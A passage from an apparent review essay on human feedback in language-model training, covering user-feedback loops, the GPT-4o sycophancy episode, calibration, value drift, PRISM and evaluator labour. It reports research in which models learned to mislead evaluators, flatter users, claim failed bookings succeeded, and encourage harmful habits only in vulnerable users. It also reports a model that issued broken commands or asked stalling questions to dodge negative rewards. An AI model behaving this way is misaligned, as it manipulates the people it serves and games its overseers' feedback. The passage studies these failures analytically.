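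The critics sometimes reported bugs that didn't exist, which could lead an evaluator to reject good work. Contractors working with a critic found about as many bugs as the critic did alone and reported fewer imaginary ones. This is a good argument for keeping a person involved, though here the person mainly filters out false alarms.

In debate, two models argue for opposing answers and a person decides who is right. Each side gains by exposing the other's errors, so the judge doesn't have to find them all. Khan and colleagues reported in 2024 that debates between more persuasive models led to more truthful answers. Wen and colleagues based their first reading reward on judgements from that project, where evaluators had no time limit. A policy trained with that reward still learned to mislead people who had three minutes to judge a single argument. This shows that careful judgements at one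 stage don't protect hurried evaluators later, but it doesn't show that debate fails, because Wen and colleagues' evaluators heard only one side.

Wen and colleagues note that most work on aids of this kind hasn't tested them on subtle, misleading errors. They name one exception, a 2022 study of written criticisms. The 2025 *Skywork-Reward-V2* test is encouraging more generally, since human labels improved its reward model much more when evaluators could use search engines and other language models. Whether a policy trained on assisted labels misleads people less still depends on how well the aid helps evaluators catch errors that training has made hard to see.

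Researchers can also examine a model's internal activity for signs that an answer is wrong. Wen and colleagues adapted a method that had detected bad code almost perfectly in a model deliberately trained to write it. On their own models, the method was not much better than guessing, so success at detecting deliberately trained deception may not carry over to deception that develops by accident.

### Users as continual evaluators

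A deployed chatbot has millions of potential evaluators. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, accept or delete suggestions, and complain when an answer is wrong. This feedback costs the developer very little and is always about the current model, so it comes closer than any paid project to keeping people involved throughout training.

Han, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, describe how Meta used heart emojis to train a chatbot model. Users of its Meta AI chatbot could add a heart to any message, and did so for about 0.1% of them. The researchers built a training set of a million messages, raising the share with hearts to 10%, and used it to train a reward model to predict which messages would receive a heart. They then trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on a mixture of this reward and two others, for helpfulness and safety, which came from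 models trained on feedback from paid evaluators.

A live test compared three versions, each on at least a million prompts. The baseline ignored hearts, the moderate version gave them a weight of 0.1, and the aggressive version gave them 0.3. The weights for helpfulness and safety stayed at 0.7 and 0.3.

- The moderate version received 9.7% more hearts than the baseline, and its helpfulness score fell by 4%.
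- The aggressive version received 28% more hearts, and its helpfulness score fell by 16%.

Because hearts are so rare, a 28% increase means only about 28 more per 100,000 messages. The versions trained on hearts sounded more cheerful, and the biggest gains came in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Their safety scores also fell. The reward model sometimes gave lower scores to correct refusals, because people seldom give hearts to refusals.

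The models also learned to say goodbye more often. Users often give a heart at the end of a pleasant chat, so messages containing "bye" had been twice as likely to get one, even though the word itself didn't earn the approval. The share of responses with the word rose from 0.72% in the baseline to 2.0% and 2.8%, and both versions asked about half as many follow-up questions. In some conversations, the aggressive version repeatedly said goodbye to a user who was still typing. Han and colleagues suggest rewarding hearts only when an answer also scores well on helpfulness.

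Conversations contain more information than emojis because users can explain what was wrong with an answer, for example that it was too long. Models often answer better once they have the user's follow-up message. *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) compares a model's behaviour with and without the follow-up, then trains the model to behave more as it does with the follow-up. This requires no ratings or separate reward model. *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction* (2025) also uses users' comments, along with their long-term conversation history. Its experiments used a fixed set of conversations, though the paper predicts major gains from a model that keeps updating as people use it.

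Some companies already run such a loop. Cursor, which makes a coding tool, collects billions of tokens from interactions with the current version of its Composer model, turns them into rewards, and can release a new version every five hours. According to a summary on daily.dev, a news site for programmers, the model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often and dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%. The model also learned to avoid negative rewards, sometimes by issuing broken commands or by asking unnecessary questions to put off risky edits.

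Cursor needs 1.5 to 2 hours to release a version of Tab, its code-completion model, and collect data for the next. The resulting model made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate. If the opportunities to make suggestions stayed the same, users accepted about as many as before (0.79 × 1.28 ≈ 1.01) and had fewer unwanted ones to dismiss. Coding suits this method because programmers often find out quickly whether a suggestion works.

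Results are harder to interpret when engagement is both the reward and the measure of success. The *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a video recommendation system that learns directly from users' behaviour. In live tests, this raised watch time by 0.610%, compared with 0.537% for training with a reward model. The report argues that learning from behaviour reduces reward hacking because behaviour directly reflects what users want. That would be true only if people always watched what they would choose on reflection. A system that learned to keep them watching against their better judgement would score just as well.

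The same doubt applies to ratings of chatbots, because people who can't see that a model is flattering them won't mark it down for it. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reviews experiments in which users rated sycophantic answers higher in quality and were more willing to use the models that gave them again. In one, participants also thought the sycophantic model was less biased.

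### Learning which users to mislead

Paid evaluators usually judge a model's conversations with somebody else, but when users give the feedback themselves, the model can respond to whatever they reveal about themselves. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied what this could lead to in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to play the users.

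The experiment started with a version of Llama 3 that had been through safety training and tested it in four settings. Simulated users discussed a harmful habit as if with a therapist, asked for help with a booking that was going to fail, wanted advice about trying something risky, or brought up politics. Feedback was batched, so in each round the latest model talked to these users, received positive or negative ratings, and was then trained on them.

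Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds. The model encouraged bad habits, claimed that failed bookings had succeeded, left out the risks of dangerous choices, and agreed with extreme political opinions. Larger Gemma 2 models changed in similar ways.

At first, all the simulated users rewarded this behaviour, which is unrealistic. Williams and colleagues therefore made only some users in the therapy setting easy to manipulate, and gave the model background details that hinted at which ones. Even when only 2% of users were vulnerable, the model learned to encourage harmful behaviour in them while giving everyone else sensible advice.

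A made-up example shows why such a small minority is enough. Suppose honest advice earns an average rating of 0.6 from everyone, while harmful encouragement earns 0.9 from vulnerable users and 0.2 from the rest. A model that encourages everyone averages 0.214, well below the 0.6 it would get by being honest. But if it encourages only the vulnerable 2% and is honest with the rest, it averages 0.98 × 0.6 + 0.02 × 0.9, or 0.606. Training therefore favours misleading only the vulnerable users, and a developer watching the average rating would see a tiny improvement.

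The researchers tried two remedies. The first, mixing in standard safety data, improved the model's scores on safety tests but had little effect on the harmful behaviour, even when safety data made up 75% of the training data. The second, having GPT-4o-mini remove harmful conversations before training, often helped. In the booking setting, however, the model stopped lying about failed bookings and learned to talk users out of booking instead, which is harder to detect.

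Standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity mostly failed to detect the change. When only 2% of users were vulnerable, the trained model's scores were the same as the original's. To find the problem, someone would have had to read conversations with the people the model had learned to treat differently.

This is evidence that continual feedback *can* teach manipulation, but it doesn't measure how often that happens. The researchers chose settings where they expected trouble. They also involved no real users, partly because they thought deploying such models would raise ethical problems. Real vulnerable users may give weaker or more varied signals. Paid evaluators are also harder to single out, because the model normally knows nothing about them. Williams and colleagues note an exception for projects like Bai and colleagues', where evaluators chat with the model themselves.

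One response, proposed in *RLHS* (2025), is to have evaluators judge an interaction after seeing what it led to. Someone who has just heard that their hotel booking succeeded is happy, but they won't be if they arrive and find no room. Since waiting for real outcomes would be slow, a model simulates them, for example by showing whether a product the chatbot recommended has the features the buyer wanted. Evaluators then don't have to guess the outcome, so the chatbot gains less by making them too optimistic.

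If the simulation is accurate, this should work well against false claims that events soon expose, but less well against harm that takes years to appear. In Williams and colleagues' risky-advice setting, simulated users rated the chatbot after acting on its advice, but they still rewarded bad advice because their first experience was pleasant. An evaluator needs to see far enough ahead to observe the harm.

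### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

The best-known real case is an update to GPT-4o in ChatGPT, which OpenAI finished releasing on April 25, 2025. The updated model flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fuelled anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes in unusual detail how this happened.

The update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial when tested separately. One was an additional reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that the changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the ratings probably increased sycophancy further because they can favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of earlier conversations also seemed to contribute in some cases. OpenAI has not published a test that removes one change at a time,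 so exactly how much the ratings contributed is unknown.

Most of the checks before release looked good. The model did well on OpenAI's fixed tests, none of which measured sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried it seemed to like it. Experienced staff at OpenAI also talk to each new model at length. None explicitly reported sycophancy, and some were more concerned about a change in tone and style, but some said the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off.

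OpenAI had to choose between the numbers and these impressions. It released the update because users had responded well, a decision it later called wrong. By Sunday, two days after the release, the problem was clear. OpenAI changed the model's standing instructions that night and began restoring the previous version on Monday, which took about a day. In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), OpenAI said it had relied too much on short-term feedback and had not fully considered how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time.

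People were involved at every stage of this episode. Ratings from a huge number of users, each reacting to a single reply, probably pushed the model towards flattery. A few testers who spent much longer with the model noticed a change but couldn't say exactly what it was. OpenAI never turned their impressions into a reward, and it had no rule that would have let the testers stop the release.

OpenAI then added tests for sycophancy to its release process and promised to give hands-on testing more weight. It also said it would treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a release, even if user ratings were good and the only evidence of a problem was testers' impressions.

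## Measured effects on accuracy and values, and whose values they are

Researchers can measure accuracy and values more directly than through the user ratings that misled OpenAI about GPT-4o. They can test accuracy by asking a model the same questions before and after human feedback. They can test values by asking it about matters on which people disagree and comparing its answers with those people's answers. Kaufmann and colleagues write that refining the reward during training could bring a model into closer agreement with human values, but that researchers still debate how well this works.

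### Accuracy before and after human feedback

OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) contains an early comparison of accuracy before and after RLHF. On multiple-choice questions from professional and academic exams, GPT-4 averaged 73.7% before and 74.0% after. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability in exams came mainly from pretraining.

But on TruthfulQA, the test of common falsehoods, GPT-4 was only slightly better than its predecessor before RLHF and much better afterwards. Asked whether you can teach an old dog new tricks, it correctly chose "yes" over the proverb. This is compatible with the exam results because exams mostly require knowledge, which comparisons rarely supply, while TruthfulQA offers tempting wrong answers that a model can learn to resist. However, OpenAI hadn't checked whether its RLHF data contained TruthfulQA questions, so the model may have already seen some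 of them.

Post-training also made GPT-4's confidence less reliable. A model is well calibrated if, among all the answers to which it gives 70% probability, about 70% are correct. Researchers usually sort answers into groups by confidence and calculate

calibration error = sum of (share of answers in the group × |accuracy − average confidence|)

Suppose a model gives 60 answers with 90% confidence and gets 70% of them right, then gives 40 with 50% confidence and gets half right. Its calibration error is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0, or 0.12. Before post-training, GPT-4's confidence closely matched its accuracy on a sample of questions from MMLU, a broad knowledge test. Afterwards the match was much worse, so its confidence was a poorer guide to which answers needed checking, even though its exam scores had barely changed.

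Later models show the same pattern. *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested Qwen 2.5, Llama 3.1 and OLMo 2 on trivia questions that the models answered in their own words. All three were better calibrated before post-training. OLMo 2's developers had published versions from several stages, and each post-trained version was worse calibrated than the original. *BaseCal* then used the probabilities that the original models assigned to the post-trained models' answers as confidence scores, which cut Llama's calibration error from 0.17 to 0.03. The original model's probabilities were therefore still a fairly good guide to which answers were doubtful.

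*The Alignment Paradox* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) followed a version of Llama 3.1 through supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wrong answers given with at least 95% confidence became more common at every stage. The paper's tables conflict on whether post-training raised or lowered accuracy, so the paper is useful only as evidence of growing overconfidence. Human feedback can't be the whole cause, because overconfidence also grew in the last stage, where automatic checks supplied the rewards.

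*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) summarises one explanation, "preference collapse", in which training towards the preferred answer draws probability away from alternatives, some of which may be correct. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) also cites benchmark scoring, because most benchmarks give zero points both for a wrong answer and for "I don't know". A model with a 30% chance of guessing correctly earns 0.3 points on average by guessing and nothing by answering "I don't know".

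Post-training can make longer answers more factual. *Stick to What You Know* (2026) compares versions of a 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model. After direct preference optimization, the model made more claims that the evidence supported and refused more questions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards then raised the share of claims that were supported. But a model trained only to imitate answers limited to what it already knew, without reinforcement learning, had a higher share than any of these versions.

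All of these studies compare whole stages of training, so they can't show whether fresher human labels would have made the models more accurate or kept their confidence reliable. If evaluators reward confident wording, as the crowdworkers in Hosking and colleagues' study seemed to, more of their labels could make calibration worse.

### When models acquire their values

For *Value Drifts*, Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025) tested models repeatedly during post-training to see when their values changed. They used prompts written by people in many countries to prepare 550 questions, such as "Should we close the gates and stop immigration?", on 11 topics. At regular intervals, the model answered each question five times. GPT-4o estimated the probability that each answer supported, opposed or was neutral toward the topic, and the researchers averaged these probabilities by topic. Two of the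 researchers checked 100 answers by hand and agreed with GPT-4o 92% of the time.

"Drift magnitude" is how much each probability changed during a stage, and "drift time" is the fraction of the stage it took to come close to its highest or lowest point. For example, if the probability of support for immigration rises from 0.30 to 0.50 over a 1,000-step stage and gets close to its peak after 100 steps, the drift magnitude is 0.20 and the drift time is 0.1.

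Supervised fine-tuning had a large and early effect. After a 3-billion-parameter Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with GPT-3.5, its probability of giving a neutral answer on immigration rose by 0.38, coming close to its peak in the first 9% of training. The same model trained on Alpaca, a set of synthetic instructions and answers, hardly became more neutral, but its probability of giving a supportive answer rose by 0.15. These shifts matched the leanings of the datasets, as 72.3% of the relevant WildChat examples were neutral and 67% of Alpaca's were supportive. People generally use both datasets to teach models to follow instructions, and may not realise that they are also teaching opinions.

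The new models may still have picked up human evaluators' preferences at that stage, because they imitated text from GPT-3.5, which had learned from human feedback.

Bhatia and colleagues next trained the models on comparisons, using Bai and colleagues' human labels and the UltraFeedback dataset. They tried direct preference optimization, PPO (the reinforcement learning algorithm behind InstructGPT) and SimPO (which also learns directly from comparisons). They report little or no drift, but that fits some topics better than others. With UltraFeedback, support on abortion rose by only 0.05 under PPO, but support on climate change rose by 0.20 under PPO and 0.27 under SimPO.

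The changes seem to have been small mainly because the two answers in a pair usually expressed similar values. If both answers support immigration and the evaluator picks the clearer one, the label trains the model to write more clearly, whatever the evaluator thinks about immigration.

To test this, the researchers had a language model write one supportive and one opposing answer to each of 9,453 prompts, and labelled the same side as preferred throughout. Direct preference optimization now raised support for immigration by 0.53 when the labels favoured support. When the labels favoured opposition, which the model had seldom expressed after fine-tuning, the model moved only part of the way towards it. PPO changed support by at most 0.02 in either direction, but the model moved more when the researchers weakened the KL penalty. The KL penalty, which is usually used to prevent overoptimization,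 can therefore also limit changes in a model's opinions.

These results suggest that asking evaluators for feedback more often will have little effect on a model's values unless the evaluators see answers that differ in values and the training method allows the policy to change. But a stance on immigration is a narrow measure of values. It doesn't show whether a model would keep a confidence or be honest with someone who disagreed with it.

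In 2026, Google DeepMind's interpretability team looked at a wider range of behaviour. They applied only supervised fine-tuning to the pretrained versions of Gemini 3.1 Pro and Gemini 3 Flash, then compared the resulting models with the released ones. The two behaved very similarly in moral dilemmas, in response to harmful requests, and on programming tasks where they could cheat. The team warned against assuming that other companies' models would do the same.

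A trait can be hard to remove even when researchers know which training stage produces it. In a follow-up, Google DeepMind's team reported that deleting fine-tuning examples with an unwanted trait often worked surprisingly poorly.

### Whose opinions models express

Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues compared models' opinions with those of the American public in *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (2023). They used 1,498 multiple-choice questions from Pew Research Center surveys, along with the answers of 60 demographic groups. For each question, they compared the probability that a model gave to each option with the share of people who chose it:

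alignment = 1 − W / (N − 1)

N is the number of options. W is the average number of places along the scale that the model's probability would have to move to match people's answers. Suppose there are four options, from "a great deal" to "not at all", and everyone chooses the first. A model that puts all its probability on the second option is one place away and scores 1 − 1/3, or 0.67. A model that puts it all on the last is three places away and scores 0.

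The table shows average scores for two OpenAI models. Davinci was only pretrained, while text-davinci-003 was also trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback.

| Group | Davinci | Text-davinci-003 | Fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Very conservative | 0.772 | 0.661 | 0.111 |
| Moderate | 0.792 | 0.705 | 0.087 |
| Liberal | 0.774 | 0.721 | 0.053 |
| Income under $30,000 | 0.801 | 0.692 | 0.109 |
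| Income of $100,000 or more | 0.777 | 0.708 | 0.069 |

After tuning, the model matched every one of these groups less well. The match fell least for liberals and most for very conservative and low-income people. The shift towards liberal and wealthy Americans that people often describe is therefore only relative.

Text-davinci-003 did worse across the board mainly because it usually gave one option more than 99% probability. For example, it gave Joe Biden an approval rating above 99%, higher than his rating among Democrats. On contentious topics, its answers resembled the most common view among liberals and moderates but did not reflect the range of opinion within those groups. Post-training seems to concentrate probability in much the same way on factual questions, where it makes the model overconfident, and on matters of opinion, where it hides disagreement between people.

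Santurkar and colleagues point out that the groups whose opinions are closest to those of OpenAI's tuned models resemble the contractors who worked on InstructGPT, many of whom were young and had degrees. Hardly any of those contractors were over 65, and all nine models in the study represented older people poorly. This suggests that the contractors' views may have shaped the models, but OpenAI hasn't disclosed who trained its commercial models. Feedback tuning also doesn't always shift a model's opinions, since a feedback-tuned model from another company, AI21 Labs, stayed close to its untuned versions. The study tested old models on survey questions, and they might have expressed different opinions in conversation.

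### What averaging does to a minority

Evaluators sometimes disagree by mistake because they get tired, miss a false claim or interpret vague instructions differently. Clearer instructions and repeated labels can help, but some disagreement remains even when everyone has understood the question. In *The PRISM Alignment Dataset*, Kirk, Whitefield and colleagues (2024) asked 1,500 people from 75 countries to talk to language models and rate the answers. Some participants asked nearly identical questions. For example, seven religious and seven non-religious people asked versions of "Does God exist?" Within such groups of questions, people still preferred different answers.

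An ordinary reward model can't separate inconsistency within each evaluator from disagreement between evaluators. If evaluators choose answer A over answer B 70% of the time, each of them may slightly prefer A and sometimes change their mind, or 70% of them may always want A and 30% always want B. The Bradley-Terry formula gives A the same lead in both cases, log(0.7/0.3), or about 0.85.

Suppose the second explanation is right, and the starting model gives each answer half the time. With a KL penalty of strength β, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of A by exp(0.85/β):

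| β | Share of responses that give A | Share that give B |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 30% |
| 0.5 | 84% | 16% |
| 0.1 | 99.98% | 0.02% |

At a β of 0.1, the minority's answer appears in about one in 5,000 responses, although 30% of evaluators preferred it. Collecting new labels from the same population would not make it more common, because 70% would still prefer the majority's answer.

Comparisons also leave out how strongly each group prefers one option. Suppose a 70% majority rates A at 60 out of 100 and B at 55, while the other 30% rate A at 10 and B at 80. A wins the vote, but B has the higher average rating, at 62.5 against 45. Using ratings would reverse the decision, though one person's 80 may not mean the same as another's.

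Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, tested whether training exaggerates a majority in practice. They took survey questions whose most common answer differed between two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, and built 11 training sets in which one group's share of the examples ranged from 0% to 100% in steps of 10 percentage points. They trained three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters on these sets, using different combinations of supervised fine-tuning, direct preference optimization and GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt.

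The researchers counted how often a model's answer matched each group's. If a training set is 70% Democratic and 85% of the matches are with Democrats, the model has exaggerated the majority by 15 points. When models answered directly, they exaggerated the majority on the training topics under every training method. The effect was weakest when training ended with GRPO and stronger when it ended with supervised fine-tuning or direct preference optimization. On other topics, models still leaned towards the majority, but less strongly.

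When models reasoned before answering, their answers stayed close to the balance in the training data. This is better for the minority than the most extreme row in the table, although the larger group still had more influence. The experiment treated each group's most common answer as the view of the whole group, so it couldn't measure what happens to dissenters within a group.

### What PRISM found about who gives feedback

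Participants in PRISM first described themselves and what they wanted from AI. They then chose their own topics, rated answers from up to four of 21 models on a slider, and continued talking to the model they rated highest. Kirk and colleagues included samples of about 300 people each from the United States and Britain, chosen to resemble each country's population in age, sex and ethnicity.

People mostly agreed that answers should be factual, fluent and helpful, rating the importance of each quality at 86 to 89 out of 100 on average. They were far more divided about whether a model should reflect their values, rating the importance of this at 54 on average. The qualities people said they wanted were only weakly related to the reasons they later gave for choosing an answer. A project that measures values through comparisons may therefore get different results from one that asks people to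 state them.

The ranking of models depended on who took part. Compared with the overall ranking, PaLM 2 fell four places among Americans, a 7-billion-parameter Llama model fell seven places among people in Asia, and a Mistral model rose seven places among people in Africa. The ranking also depended on the topic. Zephyr, a small open model, did well in controversial conversations but less well when people could talk about anything.

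Kirk and colleagues then simulated giving one group the power to choose a model for everyone. Small samples were more likely to pick a model that the population rated poorly. When only men chose, other people tended to be worse off. A sample of 100 white Americans seemed to choose better for the US population on average than a representative sample did, but worse for people who weren't white.

In PRISM's US sample, the most popular model was people's first choice only 45% of the time when it appeared alongside three others. No single model is likely to satisfy everyone, however often its developer asks for feedback. PRISM's sample is also limited, since all participants used English and did paid online work, and they were disproportionately white, Western and educated.

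One response is to train a model for each person. For *PRISM-X* (2026), Kirk, Liu and colleagues invited 530 of the original PRISM participants back two years later to compare four versions of Llama 3.1 without knowing which was which. One was generic, one had a written description of the participant, one had learned from everyone's PRISM ratings, and one had also learned a separate representation of each person's preferences.

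Participants preferred both versions trained on PRISM data to the other two, but the personalised one was only slightly better than the pooled one. Many of the preferences that affect an ordinary conversation may therefore be widely shared, which makes the two-group example look like a worst case. But not all the shared preferences were good, since both kinds of training made the model more flattering, wordier and more inclined to seek a relationship with the user.

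The study also shows that preference data can still be useful after two years. It didn't include a model trained on new ratings from the same people, so it can't show how much less useful the old ratings had become.

Other projects ask the public what rules a model should follow instead of asking for ratings, as Anthropic's Collective Constitutional AI did in 2023. This could help when opinions are divided. For example, people on both sides of the abortion debate might accept a rule that the model should explain both positions, even if each side would choose the response favoring its own position in a comparison. Kirk and colleagues also point out that people who discuss such questions as a group may reach different conclusions from people who answer alone.

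### Following values as they change

If people's values change, a model that learned only from old labels can't adapt without new information. Continual feedback could supply that information, but the new labels need enough influence to change what the model learns. Suppose a reward model has learned from 90,000 old comparisons in which 70% of people preferred A. Opinion then reverses, and only 30% prefer A in 10,000 new comparisons. In the combined data, A still wins 66% of the time. The new preference wouldn't reach a majority until the new labels outnumbered the old ones.

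This conflicts with the advice to pool comparisons from every round, which worked best against overoptimization in Wolf and colleagues' experiments. Old labels about grammar or arithmetic probably stay useful for years, while labels on contested social questions may not. A developer could give recent labels more weight on contested questions, but would have to decide which questions are contested.

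The training method also affects how easily a model's preferences can be changed. Liu and colleagues further trained models that already favoured one political party. A second round of supervised fine-tuning on roughly balanced data removed the preference, however strong it was. Direct preference optimization on balanced data left most of it in place, and models with an extreme preference needed a clear majority of examples from the other side. For some training sequences that included GRPO, no mixture of data restored the balance. Up-to-date labels may therefore have little effect if the model has already learned a strong preference.

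The opposite risk is that a model follows a change in the evaluators when the public hasn't changed. In the earlier example with a β of 0.1, a policy gives answer A 88% of the time if 55% of evaluators prefer it, but only 12% of the time if 45% do. A data company that replaced one in ten of its evaluators could cause this reversal without anyone changing their mind. New instructions could do the same. OpenAI reports that GPT-4 sometimes gave harmful advice or refused innocent requests, and that unclear instructions to labellers can cause this. Revising the instructions may fix the problem, but it makes labels from before and after the revision hard to compare.

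Repeating the same kind of comparison throughout a project, as Stiennon and colleagues did, can reveal that judgements have changed. To find out why, a developer would need to know who gave each label and under which instructions, and to ask some of the same people again. PRISM records participants in a way that makes this possible. Most companies' preference data isn't public, so outsiders can't check whether they do anything similar.

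None of these studies tested whether asking evaluators more often improves a model's values. Bai and colleagues' controlled test of fresh labels measured only which policy crowdworkers preferred. Bhatia and colleagues and Liu and colleagues measured opinions, but used fixed datasets. A direct test would give two copies of a model the same number of labels from the same people under the same instructions, all at the start for one copy and throughout training for the other. The labeled pairs would have to include answers that differ in values. People who had given none of the labels, including members of minority groups, would then judge both models on questions not used in training either one.

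## What continual evaluation costs, and what is used in place of people

A test like that would be expensive because it would take so much of people's time. Human feedback looked cheap in 2017, when Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels for an Atari game took about five hours of work, or $36 at the US minimum wage. Renting a computer for the day-long training run cost about $25. They saw little to gain from reducing the number of labels further, since labeling already cost about as much as computing.

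### A weekly programme at today's rates

Those evaluators spent about four seconds on each pair of clips. Comparing two chatbot answers can take minutes, and hourly rates have risen too. According to the Swedish article *Så mycket tjänar läkare och jurister på att träna AI* in Dagens PS, a typical AI trainer earns $31 an hour, and experts who work through Mercor, a company that supplies them to AI developers, average $111. Both figures come from Mercor.

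Pay for similar work varies widely. AITraining.jobs' *The AI Training Rate Card*, which tracks job adverts, gives a median of $90 an hour for maths and science work open to US residents in early December 2026. In law, medicine and finance, the median ranged from $24 on one platform to $300 on another. PYMNTS's *AI Labs Pay Lawyers $400 an Hour to Train Models* (2026) describes adverts offering attorneys more than that.

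Suppose a developer wants 5,000 new comparisons every week and each takes five minutes, which adds up to about 417 hours of work.

| Who judges | Hourly rate | One comparison | One week | Six weeks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Typical AI trainer | $31 | $2.58 | $12,900 | $77,500 |
| Average Mercor expert | $111 | $9.25 | $46,250 | $277,500 |
| Lawyer at $400 an hour | $400 | $33.33 | $166,700 | $1,000,000 |

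The typical trainer's week costs about 360 times what Christiano and colleagues paid for the same number of labels. Most of the increase is because each judgement takes about 80 times longer; the hourly rate is only about four times higher.

The table covers only wages. A developer also pays the supplier's fee and has to train evaluators and check their work. Lambert, in *Preference Data*, puts a small contract at about $500,000 for six weeks, or about $83,000 a week. He thinks developers have probably spent millions of dollars on data that never went into a finished model. At the first two rates in the table, wages for Meta's largest weekly batch of Llama 2 data (249,356 comparisons) would be between $640,000 and $2.3 million.

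A given number of labels costs the same in wages whether people supply them before training or during it. But continual feedback has other drawbacks, including the engineering difficulties that Ziegler and colleagues ran into and the time spent waiting for labels. If a training run uses 500 chips that rent for $2 an hour each and has to stop for a day because the labels are late, the idle chips cost $24,000, nearly twice the typical trainers' wages for the week. Collecting labels in batches avoids most of this expense, since the developer can use the chips for something else while waiting, but every round then needs another training run.

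Experiments with simulated evaluators suggest that one fresh label can replace several old ones, in which case fresh labels could still save money overall. Nobody has measured how many old labels a fresh one replaces when people do the labeling.

### Experts are hard to find

Developers who can pay for experts and data may still not get them. Mercor's chief executive, Brendan Foody, says AI developers want three to four times as many experts as the company can supply, according to Dagens PS. Lambert writes that data companies favour customers with large budgets or famous names, and that some customers got the data they had paid for only after threatening legal or financial action.

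Better models also make experts' work harder. Much of the job is to write a question that the model gets wrong and then correct its answer. Bogdan Grechuk, a mathematician who does this for the data company Surge AI, said he devised problems that he was sure no model would solve for two years. He gave them to the latest version of ChatGPT and had an answer in half an hour. If an expert needs several attempts to find one useful question, each useful question costs several times as much, even at the same hourly rate.

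### The people who read ChatGPT conversations

OpenAI still pays for a great deal of human judgement. In *Inside ‘Project Lily’*, a report for the news site 404 Media, Cox (2026) reported that hundreds of contractors read real ChatGPT conversations, then rate and criticise the chatbot's replies. Internal documents show that the contractors are training ChatGPT to flatter users less and to stop talking as if it were human. Anthropic told Cox that it also uses human review to improve its models.

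Project Lily is one of the clearest known examples of people judging a widely used chatbot on its real conversations. Reviewers earn over $50 an hour, according to Tom's Hardware's *ChatGPT transcripts are reportedly read by humans to improve responses*. One reviewer called the work "very rote" and said the guidelines keep changing and often contradict themselves. A reward model trained on several months of these ratings would therefore learn from several different standards at once.

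Project Lily's reviewers flag obvious mistakes but don't otherwise grade factual accuracy, so their work could make ChatGPT less flattering without making it more accurate. Tom's Hardware infers that at least one other team checks facts.

Using real conversations raises serious privacy concerns. People tell ChatGPT about their health, relationships and work, and the person who spoke to Cox doubted that users imagine a contractor reading it. Reviewers don't see usernames, and OpenAI first runs conversations through a program called Privacy Filter, but the company admits that personal details can get through. The Insider's *OpenAI платит людям-подрядчикам за чтение личных переписок пользователей с ChatGPT*, a Russian summary of Cox's reporting, explains that the program can miss unusual identifiers and ambiguous references to private matters.

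Reviewers may also see a summary of what ChatGPT remembers about the user, which can include interests and possibly a location. A few such details could identify someone even without a name.

ChatGPT's consumer plans allow OpenAI to train on conversations unless the user opts out, while its business and education plans don't by default. Opting out doesn't remove earlier conversations. Anthropic reviews conversations only from users who have turned on a setting to help improve its models, and it removes account details first. Requiring users to opt in is stricter on privacy, but it makes the feedback less representative if those who opt in differ from those who don't.

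### When evaluators cheat

Some of the people hired to provide human judgement have been passing off a model's judgement as their own. One contractor quoted in *People Training OpenAI's AI Fired for Using AI to Train the AI* (Cox, 2026) said that colleagues use AI "all the time" and are frequently fired for it. Some of OpenAI's projects can involve more than 10,000 contractors. Reviewers check their work for signs of AI use, such as repeated words or suspiciously fast completion. The reviewers are not allowed to use AI-detection software, which their instructions call unreliable, or Grammarly.

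A contractor who secretly pastes in a chatbot's answer adds nothing to it, so a developer paying $50 an hour gets an opinion it could have bought for about a cent. The bigger problem is that the developer doesn't know which labels are human. Approved AI aids are different because they can help evaluators notice mistakes.

Another contractor, who had worked for several AI companies, told Cox about choosing answers at random or deliberately picking the worst one, but doubted that it made much difference among hundreds of others. Arithmetic supports this. Suppose honest evaluators pick the better answer 73% of the time, and a saboteur always does the opposite of what an honest evaluator would. If 1% of evaluators are saboteurs, the better answer still wins 72.5% of the time. Sabotage does the most damage where evaluators are scarcest and most expensive. If one of only five lawyers on a specialist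 project is a saboteur, the better answer wins 64% of the time.

### Working conditions

凤凰网's *他们的新工作，是教AI取代自己* (2026), a Chinese version of a feature by The Verge and New York Magazine, follows a writer called Katya who lost her content-marketing work to AI and then took a job training it. Mercor required her to install monitoring software and never told her which company her work was for. The project stopped without warning two days after she started and never resumed. Her next offer arrived on a Sunday evening, 45 minutes before the introductory meeting.

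In Bianet's *Humans in the machine*, a communications expert describes a client that sharply cut the time allowed for each task, withheld pay when people took longer, and tripled the workforce so that workers had to compete for tasks. Dagens PS mentions workers who reported earning as little as €3 an hour, although one recruiter had advertised €26 or more.

These individual, often anonymous accounts can't show how common such treatment is. But they agree about time pressure, which can also affect the labels. One rater of Google's models told the Guardian that shrinking time limits made her question the quality of her work, according to casilli.fr's *The Guardian Did the Right Thing (and I’m Even Mentioned in It)*. In 2023 a contractor warned the US Congress that the pace would make Google's chatbot Bard "faulty" and "dangerous". Wen and colleagues found that evaluators with three minutes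 per question accepted most of a trained model's wrong answers. A company that cuts the time per task to save money is therefore probably getting worse judgements as well as treating people badly.

### Letting a model make the comparisons

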